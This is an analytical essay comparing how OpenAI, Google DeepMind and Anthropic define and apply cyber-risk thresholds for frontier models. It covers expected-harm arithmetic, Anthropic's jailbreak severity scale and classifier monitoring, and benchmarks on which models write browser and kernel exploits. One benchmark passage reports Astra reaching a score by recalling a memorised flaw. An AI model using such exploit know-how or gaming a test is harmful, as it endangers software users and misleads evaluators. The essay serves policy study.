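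The phrase "many critical systems" is also open to dispute. Browsers, operating systems and databases are critical in the broad sense that almost every organisation runs them, including hospitals and power companies. In a narrower sense, critical systems are those that directly control equipment such as turbines or water pumps, and OpenAI has published no zero-day exploit by Astra against systems of that kind. Outsiders also cannot count the systems involved, because OpenAI has withheld product names while vendors prepare patches. The published evidence makes a good case that Astra reached the threshold through its ability to find and exploit flaws, but only if "critical" is read broadly.

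The case for the other route is weaker. Astra did well on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, but neither company reported that Astra had devised a new strategy, which the definition requires.

OpenAI has also not published a score below which Astra would have stayed at High. In the biological part of the system card, it gives an indicative threshold for each current test, even where it admits that choosing one was difficult. For the cyber tests, it gives only results and a conclusion. Astra is far ahead of Sol, but readers cannot tell where between the two models OpenAI would have placed the boundary.

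OpenAI described the harm it wanted to prevent more specifically than it had in 2025. Its catastrophic scenarios for Astra are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance with "multibillion-dollar consequences". Multibillion-dollar damage could be far less than the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. For each scenario, the company considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that attackers need. This test is similar to the productivity measure that OpenAI dropped along with the medium level, but the company now uses it to plan safeguards and has published no figures for it.

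### A new framework that has yet to appear

OpenAI's April 2025 framework described safeguard and security standards only for High. At Critical, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

Astra reached the Critical level before OpenAI had set the safeguards standard for it. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face and held back certain larger runs for longer. But it restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical under the existing framework. OpenAI could argue that the isolation, encryption and monitoring it had added by then amounted to a Critical standard in practice, and its Safety Advisory Group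 did review the safeguards before the release. That may satisfy the purpose of the rule, but it is harder to reconcile with the framework's order, in which OpenAI would set the standard first and then judge a model against it.

OpenAI had promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework by building on it and extending beyond it. eWeek reported that OpenAI considered the framework obsolete for systems with autonomous hacking abilities, which is a stronger claim than any in the company's announcement. OpenAI described changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training, but did not propose new definitions of High or Critical.

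The next major document, "Managing frontier AI risk", appeared on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, it divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, when it cannot yet count on a model to behave as intended, and more on the model's own training once people are using it. If the evidence of safety is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release. These measures concern how OpenAI handles a capable model, and there is no sign that it changed the definition of one, so the April 2025 wording appears to be still in force.

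It is also unclear whether OpenAI has given a separate cyber rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The framework may not require one, because it applies to a new model only if the model might reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. OpenAI prepared such a report for GPT-6 Astra. A new rating could not be higher anyway, because Critical is the top level. Unless OpenAI adds a level, a later model that could disable a regional water supply would get the same rating as one that can break out of a browser.

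## Google DeepMind's threshold for added expected harm

Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by the damage that would follow if attackers had the model, unlike OpenAI, which defines its thresholds by what a model can do. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and has only one for cyberattacks, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches this level if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". According to a footnote, "additional" means relative to a baseline without generative AI.

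Before releasing a model at this level, Google must prepare a safety case (an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level), and an internal body must accept it. Google can keep developing the model and using it internally in the meantime.

### What Google would have to measure

Expected harm is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up, so a 10% chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $10. For cyberattacks, Google would need to estimate how many attacks people would attempt in a year, how many would succeed and how much damage each success would do. It would need to do this for a world with the model and again for a world without generative AI. The additional expected harm is the difference between the two totals.

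Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt 200 attacks on hospitals a year and succeed in 5% of them, doing $20 million of damage each time. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A model that doubles their success rate adds another $200 million. If the model also attracts new attackers and attempts rise to 500, the expected harm becomes $1 billion, of which the model has added $800 million. A trial might measure the doubled success rate but not the 300 extra attempts, which account for three-quarters of the added harm.

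Uplift is therefore the part of the definition that Google can most easily test. "Sufficient" sets no separate standard, since uplift is sufficient if it adds enough harm. Google's biological threshold specifies "low to medium resourced actors" and a set of reference scenarios, but the cyber threshold has neither, so the attacker receiving the uplift could be a novice or a government. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies write threat scenarios specifying the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. Google would need scenarios like these before it could fill in any of the numbers above.

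Google counts only "high impact" attacks but doesn't define the phrase. Anyone applying it would have to decide whether it refers to the target or to the damage. For example, a break-in at a water utility's billing office hits an operator of critical infrastructure but doesn't interrupt the water supply.

The baseline is hard to estimate because nobody can observe a world without generative AI any more. Researchers can withhold AI from a control group in a trial, but not from the criminals whose yearly attacks they want to count. They could use figures from before 2022, but the software and the criminal market have since changed for reasons other than AI. Google also doesn't specify how to account for defenders, who could offset some of the added harm by using the same model to find and patch flaws.

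### One large attack or five hundred small ones

The last phrase, "at severe scale", is hard to apply even with perfect estimates, because Google gives no figure for severe harm and it's unclear what has to be severe.

Consider two invented models. The first adds a 1% chance of a single attack that does $50 billion of damage. The second leads to 500 extra intrusions that cost $1 million each. Both add $0.5 billion of expected harm:

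- 0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion
- 500 × $1 million = $0.5 billion

If "severe" describes the total expected harm, Google has to treat the two models alike. If the threshold is California's $1 billion, neither model would reach it. To reach it, the first would need to add a 2% chance of the $50 billion attack, and the second would need to cause 1,000 intrusions. If the threshold is $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's figure, even a model that made the attack certain would fall short.

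If "severe" describes each attack, Google would count only attacks that are severe by themselves. With a threshold of $1 billion per attack, the first model's attack would count, but the second model's intrusions would not, even if there were a million of them and they did $1 trillion of damage in total. Under this reading, the definition also has no minimum for the added probability of an attack, though Google would presumably ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of the $50 billion attack.

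The second reading fits the rest of the framework better. Google describes critical levels in general as posing a "heightened risk of severe harm", which separates the likelihood of the harm from its size. "High impact" also seems to rule out routine million-dollar break-ins. The threshold probably covers the first model, if $50 billion counts as severe harm, but not the second.

The two models would also produce very different evidence of harm. Insurers and police might notice one model's 500 extra intrusions within a year. If the other model's 1% chance of an attack applied each year, there would be about a 90% chance of no such attack in ten years, so a decade without one would be weak evidence of whether Google's estimate was right.

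### How the wording changed

Until September 2025, Google had a separate threshold that could have covered the 500 intrusions.

| Version | Level | What the model must do | Recommended security for its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Cyber autonomy 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly protected organisations | None specified |
| 1.0, May 2024 | Cyber enablement 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure | None specified |
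| 2.0, February 2025 | Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on weakly protected organisations | Level 2 |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Cyber uplift 1 | Significantly assist high-impact attacks, cutting their overall cost or resources at least tenfold | Level 2 |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Cyber uplift 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2 |
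| 3.1, April 2026 | Cyber uplift 1 | The same | Level 2+ |

The autonomy level in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was the easiest to test. Evaluators could build copies of poorly protected office networks, give the model a goal and see whether it broke in without help. The networks wouldn't need to be hardened, because "opportunistic" attackers take whichever victims they can get. A model that could break into forty such networks by itself would clearly have reached the level. Google described little harm directly in the level, but explained that automation would make such attacks cheaper and allow attackers to carry them out at scale.

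The amateur level described a much more recognisable harm, in which a person with little training cuts off a region's electricity. That would be clearly serious even without a dollar figure. Evaluators could recruit amateurs and measure how far they got in the early stages of an attack with the model's help. They could not let the amateurs black out a region, so they would still have had to infer whether the amateurs could complete the attack.

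Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced a cyber threshold based on what an amateur could do with one based on a tenfold reduction in the overall cost of an attack. An evaluator could in principle measure the reduction by adding up the labour, tools and computing that an attack requires, with and without the model. Because the reduction had to be overall, a model couldn't reach the level by making one stage easy. If an attack costs $1 million, including $300,000 to develop the exploit, a model that made exploits free would cut the total by 30%. A tenfold reduction would require saving $900,000, so the model would have to do most of the work at nearly every stage.

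A tenfold saving doesn't translate into a fixed amount of harm, however. A gang limited by money might attack ten times as often, but cheaper attacks may change little for a gang limited by how many ransoms it can negotiate or how much money it can launder. Google acknowledged in version 2.0 that it was "not clear" how far its levels would translate into real-world harm, and said it had chosen them to be conservative. Its explanation of the uplift level was more concrete than the level itself. Google was concerned that fairly well-resourced attackers would strike critical businesses, national governments and critical infrastructure more often because each attack would cost them less.

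Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) made harm the criterion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the strictest governance. A good argument for this change is that a threshold based on harm can distinguish a tenfold saving on a trivial attack, which hardly matters, from a twofold saving on another NotPetya, which might matter a great deal. It should also spare Google from preparing a safety case for a capability that saves attackers money but does little damage.

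The new definition is narrower but harder to test. Version 1.0 described an attacker and gave an example of the damage, and version 2.0 specified a tenfold saving. Since version 3.0 the definition has had none of these, although it refers to harm more directly than the tenfold saving did. Google still has to make an uncertain estimate of the harm a capability would lead to, but it now does this each time it assesses a model instead of when it chooses the threshold. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without knowing Google's scenarios and estimates.

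Dropping the autonomy level also changed which models need extra safeguards. Under version 3.1, Google considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of its levels. A model whose only effect was the 500 million-dollar intrusions would probably qualify. Google might still restrict its release, because it applies some safeguards below its thresholds and has other safety policies.

### Security level 2+ and no lower cyber level

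Google recommends "Security level 2+" for protecting the weights of a model that reaches the cyber threshold. The numbers come from RAND, an American research institute that grades protection from level 1 to level 5 by how capable a thief it should stop. Google added the "plus" to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. It may include identity checks for staff with sensitive access, reviews of training data for tampering, and a team that can respond to incidents at any hour.

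Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it considers higher security "likely not warranted". It reasons that defenders could respond to a theft with automated defences and society could adapt, while tighter security would slow innovation. It does recommend security level 4, despite the drawbacks, for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams.

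The argument from automated defence is reasonable for browsers and office software, where a defender's model can find the same flaws as the thief's and the maker can release a patch within days. It's much weaker for operational technology, where operators install patches late or not at all. The systems whose failure could do the most harm would therefore be the last to benefit from the defence Google relies on. Google used the same reasoning in version 3.0, when it recommended plain level 2, so the reasoning explains why the level isn't higher but not why it rose. In its list of changes, Google says the increase is meant to protect against non-state attackers and insiders.

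The lower thresholds in version 3.1, called tracked capability levels, cover chemical and biological weapons but not cyberattacks. Google says it may add more levels as its threat modelling develops. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes these levels because they bring in safeguards before a risk becomes severe, but finds the line between significant and severe harm unclear.

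A lower cyber level would be useful even with that ambiguity. Criminals regularly carry out damaging cyberattacks, whereas mass-casualty biological attacks are very rare, so there is more evidence on which to base a lower threshold for cyber than for biology. A lower level could cover a model that made ransomware much more common without making any single attack severe.

Google also has an alert threshold for cyber, set slightly below the critical level. A model that crosses it may reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment, so Google examines the model more closely and prepares a response plan. Google can move the alert threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level.

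### What Google has concluded about Gemini

In February 2026, Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had crossed the cyber alert threshold but not reached the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), in a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, reports the same result for the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. The passage refers to "the levels of uplift required" for the critical level, but the framework does not specify them. Google must therefore have some internal standard for how much uplift would add severe expected harm.

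Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, calls its harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is little historical or empirical data. The company uses them to prioritize scenarios and to get a rough idea of the harm involved. Cyber analysts have far more data on ordinary intrusions, but they have no cases of attacks well beyond the size of NotPetya, where an estimate of severe harm would matter most.

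Google's later releases came with tighter cyber safeguards. In July 2026 it released Gemini 3.6 Flash with "enhanced Frontier Safety safeguards" against cyber misuse (Help Net Security, 2026, *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter*). It then offered Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). In late October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a still stronger model with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*), and again gave cyber defenders access first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*).

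These release arrangements don't show whether either Gemini 4 model reached the critical level, because Google can add safeguards before a model reaches it. Google's framework also allows a small release to trusted testers without a full capability assessment, provided that the responsible internal body would accept the risk even if the model had reached the level. The February finding doesn't apply to Gemini 4 either, because Gemini 4 is a newer and more capable generation.

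Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a cyber assessment with its own threat models and independent external testing. It also covers how well the cyber safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. As in version 3.1, Google assesses chemical and biological risk against both a critical and a tracked level, but cyber risk only against a critical one. Version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late July, with no sign of a replacement since.

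## Anthropic's treatment of cyber risk

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has no cyber threshold. OpenAI and Google both promise stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a defined level of cyber capability. Anthropic's policy does not, although the company covers cyberattacks in a separate document written for regulators. Anthropic still withheld a model from the public in April 2026, largely because of the model's hacking ability, nearly five months before OpenAI declared a model Critical.

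### Four thresholds, none for cyber

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. In it, Anthropic sets thresholds for four kinds of AI system:

- systems that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- systems that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- systems with enough access and autonomy inside an important organisation to sabotage it in a way that makes a later global catastrophe more likely
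- systems that automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons development

Hacking comes into these thresholds only indirectly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how a model might sabotage an AI developer or a government by inserting security flaws into code and exploiting them. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic also recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That argument would have to cover cyberattacks. However, a model that was good at breaking into power companies but poor at research would not reach the threshold.

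The previous edition of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had "Cyber Operations" as the only entry on its list of capabilities that needed further investigation. The entry described a model that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic wrote that such a model could pose serious risks, but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It promised to consult experts, test its models and document notable results, and aimed to set a threshold in a later version.

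Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, without resolving the question it had deferred. None of the four revisions since then has restored the category.

The lack of a cyber threshold matters less than it would have in the original policy. In that policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Adding a cyber threshold to the current policy would therefore not necessarily require Anthropic to withhold a model.

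Listing cyberattacks as a threat would oblige Anthropic to assess the risk in public. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that estimates the danger remaining after safeguards for each listed threat and discusses whether its models have crossed the threshold. It must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed for chemical, biological, misalignment or research risks. Anthropic can add other threats to these reports, but the policy does not require it to include cyberattacks. The February report has a chapter on each of the four listed risks and none on cyber.

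### The framework written for regulators

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53, covers cyber offence. According to Anthropic, it sorts model capabilities into tiers for each category of risk. It also describes the company's safeguards, its protection of model weights and its response to safety incidents.

The cyber tiers take account of an attack's novelty, persistence and degree of automation, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. In the billing-office attack, novelty would presumably depend on whether the model used new techniques, persistence on how long it could keep its access to the network, and automation on how much of the work a person had to do. All three describe the attack rather than the damage it causes. Jackson and colleagues add that Anthropic does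 not explicitly link these tiers to thresholds, so a higher tier may not trigger safeguards the way OpenAI's High level does.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the framework's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers large-scale harm "including but not limited to" more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in financial damages. Lost sales and idle factories fit "financial damages" more naturally than they fit California's wording, which refers to property. The definition also omits California's condition that the model carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so it could cover help given to a human attacker. An attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover could count as catastrophic under this definition, though not under the one in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

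When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it welcomed SB 53 because the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and less than eight weeks later Anthropic removed cyber operations from its voluntary policy. That same month, the Frontier Model Forum, which includes Anthropic, wrote that every member had published a framework identifying advanced cyber threats as a key risk. After the change to the voluntary policy, Anthropic met that description only through its compliance framework.

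### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human direction. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software and restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity work.

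In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed the model against all four of the policy's thresholds and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but it still considered the model too dangerous for general release. The two judgements are compatible because widespread hacking could do a great deal of damage without threatening civilisation, and because the policy's risk categories did not include cyberattacks.

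Anthropic had already said in version 2.2 of its policy that it would consider phased releases and different levels of access for models with advanced cyber capabilities. But it had not specified how capable a model would have to be for these measures to apply.

The lack of a threshold may have mattered more before the release. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February, the day the rewritten policy took effect. The company first held a 24-hour review, but this was to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires safeguards during development, so a similar rule at Anthropic might have applied from the first day of internal use.

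Anthropic monitored its Glasswing partners with classifiers, automated systems that flag suspicious requests. It did not block flagged requests, because defenders have legitimate reasons to search for flaws and write exploits. The release's safety therefore depended heavily on which organisations Anthropic chose and how well they controlled access.

A restricted release can reduce the expected harm from a model without changing what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. The multiplier is below 1 for restricted access and can be above 1 if the developer publishes the weights. As an invented example, suppose a public release would add $10 billion of expected harm a year. If the multiplier for limiting access to vetted partners were 0.05, the expected harm would fall to $500 million.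 The right multiplier is hard to find, and Anterola and colleagues say that their evidence is weakest on how well different release conditions work.

### What Fable blocks

Anthropic later divided its strongest models into two lines. Fable is generally available but blocks dangerous cyber work, while Mythos is for vetted users. For Fable 5, Anthropic published a list grouping uses into four classes and warned that the details might change.

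| Class | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, worms, sabotage of power or water systems, attacks on internet routing | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, security assessments of industrial controls | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
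| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

Under these rules, Fable should help the water utility's staff patch their remote-access program. It should not help an attacker steal passwords, move through the office network, write ransomware or interfere with the pumps. The rules cause the most difficulty for a security consultant hired by the utility to break into its network and report the weaknesses. The consultant makes many of the same requests as the attacker, and Anthropic blocks both because it cannot yet reliably tell which of them has permission. Professionals whom Anthropic has vetted can get around this problem through access to Mythos.

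Anthropic sorts requests by type of activity and sets no minimum for potential damage, so it prohibits defacing a website as well as sabotaging a power grid. Anthropic explains that the prohibited activities are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. The Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, concerns the most severe potential harms.

Many of the crimes that Fable's safeguards address are tiny by comparison. Jackson and colleagues report that in 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in one month, and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. If all 17 had paid that much, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion in the compliance framework.

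A two-week loss of a region's water supply falls between these extremes. It probably wouldn't destabilise global systems, so the Responsible Scaling Policy's definition would not cover it, but it might well cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which would meet the compliance framework's definition. Anthropic intends Fable to refuse to help sabotage the water pumps in any case, so Fable doesn't need to estimate the harm first.

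Some prohibited attacks could plausibly cause enough harm to meet even the Responsible Scaling Policy's much higher bar. Anthropic's list includes attacks on the internet's main address servers and on certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. A successful attack on these could disrupt banking, communications and trade in many countries at once. The policy doesn't explain why it sets no threshold for such scenarios. The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, although scams account for much of the internet crime loss that the FBI records. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some activities of this kind.

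### Grading jailbreaks

Fable's blocks are useful only if attackers cannot easily get around them. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

To rate a jailbreak, Anthropic adds up its scores on four measures:

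- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill attackers need to turn it into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily attackers can find or obtain it

A jailbreak that offers no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. For other jailbreaks, the total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. Anthropic might raise the level if a jailbreak has no quick fix, or if it has already produced something dangerous, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

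Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a logging component used by a vast number of applications. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because it would have given attackers a way into systems all over the world. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0. The model's output would be essentially the same, but it would have no value to attackers because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

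This makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, because a security team with a hundred reports should start with the ones that give attackers something new. A technique can also count as severe if it saves attackers a lot of expertise, time or money on a harmful task, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A CJS-0 rating reflects only how little the jailbreak adds to the danger. The software flaw itself can still be dangerous. A factory that never patched Log4Shell, for example, is still exposed to it.

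However, a moving baseline can hide a large increase in danger over several releases. If each new model is 20% better at finding flaws than the best one already available, the fifth will be about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) as good as the model available at the start. Jackson and colleagues warn that developers who compare new models with earlier AI systems can come to accept rising levels of harm as normal progress.

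Anthropic avoids this problem in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by comparing new models with the best AI models of 2023. The jailbreak scale has a different purpose, so it doesn't need the same fixed baseline. However, Anthropic also uses a moving baseline to decide which flaws Fable may look for. Fable may find flaws that other widely available models can already detect, but it is supposed to refuse to find ones they would miss, so the rule lets Fable do more as competing models improve.

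### The argument over a fixed threshold

Anthropic's main argument for waiting to set a cyber threshold was that defenders can use the same capabilities as attackers. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic justified strong safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons partly by saying it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. For cyber operations, it thought defensive uses might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. Mythos Preview partly supported this view, because Anthropic could give software maintainers a chance to find and patch flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

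This is a good argument for flexible safeguards, but it doesn't rule out a threshold. Anthropic could specify a capability level at which it must decide who gets access and explain its decision, and still give the model to defenders. OpenAI has a Critical threshold and also released Astra, initially limiting the most advanced cyber features to a small group.

Anthropic objects more broadly to fixing details in advance. It says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. It has also found that listing required controls for future models is too rigid, so it prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. OpenAI's experience somewhat supports this view. Its written thresholds left the meaning of "hardened" unclear when it assessed Astra, and the model reached Critical before OpenAI had set the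 safeguards standard for that level.

Jackson and colleagues agree with part of this objection. They criticise yes-or-no thresholds for treating a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous. But they want to replace such thresholds with measurable estimates of probability and harm, which would commit developers to more detail.

Anterola and colleagues make the most direct case against Anthropic's approach. They object that Anthropic continues to test cyber capabilities even though no result would require safeguards under its policy. More generally, they argue that outsiders can't hold developers to the same standard when thresholds are missing or impossible to compare. A developer with weak rules can then claim to be as careful as its competitors, which puts pressure on stricter developers to relax their rules. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for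 all developers, based on expected harm, that each company could exceed. Their comparison covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but not the tiers in the compliance framework, so it somewhat understates what Anthropic has written about cyber risk.

The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it restricted Mythos Preview when its policy did not require it to. A threshold would have made the release more cautious only if it had also required Anthropic to limit its own staff's use of the model. But a voluntary decision about one model is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do with the next, particularly if a competitor has already released something similar. Anthropic explained its 2026 policy rewrite by arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The same reasoning could lead it to loosen its cyber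 restrictions.

Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge when a model poses a significant danger in any of the four risk areas the policy covers, even if competing models make its own contribution small. The policy sets no equivalent duty for cyberattacks. If Anthropic relaxed Fable's restrictions because other models had caught up, outsiders could see which uses it had begun to allow but would have no fixed standard for judging whether the model had become safe enough for them.

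## Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws

Most of the cyber results that Anthropic and OpenAI publish concern the first steps of the billing-office attack, finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. These are separate skills. A model may notice a suspicious line of code but be unable to use it to gain unauthorised access, and it can exploit a flaw described in a public advisory without having found the flaw itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing.

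The developers run these tests with their safeguards switched off. Anthropic reports no cyber scores for Fable 5.1, the version on general release, because its classifiers flag the test tasks and pass them to an older, weaker model.

### The tests OpenAI retired

OpenAI's earlier ratings relied partly on capture-the-flag puzzles. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI mostly used the hardest, "professional" tier of a public collection and counted a puzzle as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. The scores rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*.

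CVE-Bench uses real web applications with known flaws. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 applications and gave the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. To succeed, the model had to achieve one of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files or gaining wider permissions. The test therefore covered both finding and exploiting flaws, but only flaws already known to be exploitable.

While OpenAI still used these tests, it said high scores were necessary but not sufficient for its High level. One reason is that every puzzle has a solution, while a real program may have no usable flaw. Another is that nobody monitors the network during the tests. By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced both tests with four public benchmarks and two internal ones.

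### One task from start to score

ExploitBench, which both companies use, contains 41 flaws that Google has fixed in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the patch that fixed it and an old version of V8 that still has it. In OpenAI's version of the test, the model also gets the source code and a short description. These materials show roughly where the flaw is, and the model's task is to write an exploit.

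The model starts by writing a small program that reaches the faulty code and makes the browser's V8 engine misbehave or crash. A crash alone doesn't give an attacker control, so the model then tries to read and change memory that should be off limits, and to get past the barrier V8 uses to contain that kind of damage. The highest achievement is making V8 run any code the model chooses. Automatic checks confirm each of the 16 achievements. They repeat the exploit with memory arranged differently each time, so the model can't succeed by writing in an address that happened to work once.

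In a real attack on the billing office, a clerk would first have to open a malicious web page. The exploit would then give the attackers control of the part of the browser that displays that page. They would still need to escape Chrome's sandbox to reach the rest of the clerk's computer.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 of the 16 achievements without prompts to keep trying. Mythos Preview had averaged 9.55 in the spring, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Mythos 5.1 reached full control in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

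Astra's lead may be much smaller than those two percentages suggest. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts reaches full control, while Anthropic's 54% is the share of all runs that succeeded. If Mythos 5.1 had a 54% chance on every flaw, at least one of five attempts would succeed on about 98% of them (1 − 0.46⁵). The real figure is probably lower, because some flaws will be much harder for the model than others, but nobody can rank the two models from these numbers.

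Astra may also have memorized some of the answers. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different V8 flaw from the following year and used it to take control. OpenAI suspected that memorization had inflated the score, so it built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI says this version has 20 flaws. Astra scored 39.0% on it and its predecessor Sol scored 11.5%, according to a table in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

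The drop from 100% to 39% cannot be attributed to memorization alone. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full control, whereas the old score gave credit for partial progress and for the best of five attempts. The new flaws may also be harder. Still, the new result is stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score, because Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol on flaws that neither model could have seen in advance. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits.

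The ability to turn a patch into an exploit matters outside browsers too, because most attacks use known flaws that someone has been slow to fix. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) described tests on recently patched software. Mythos crashed Windows using 18 of 21 flaws in the system's core and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in 5.7 hours. It also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

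### Harder and easier exploit tests

ExploitGym tests models on 869 flaws in the Linux kernel, V8 and a wide range of other programs. For each flaw, the model gets the source code and an input that triggers the flaw. It must then take control of the target and read a secret that changes on each run. Partial progress earns no credit. Astra succeeded on 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Sol scored 30.3%, according to noze.

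A perfect score on ExploitGym is probably impossible. Its developers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws in an earlier, slightly larger version allow an attacker to take control in the default setting. If that also holds for the current version, Astra has solved about two-thirds of the solvable problems.

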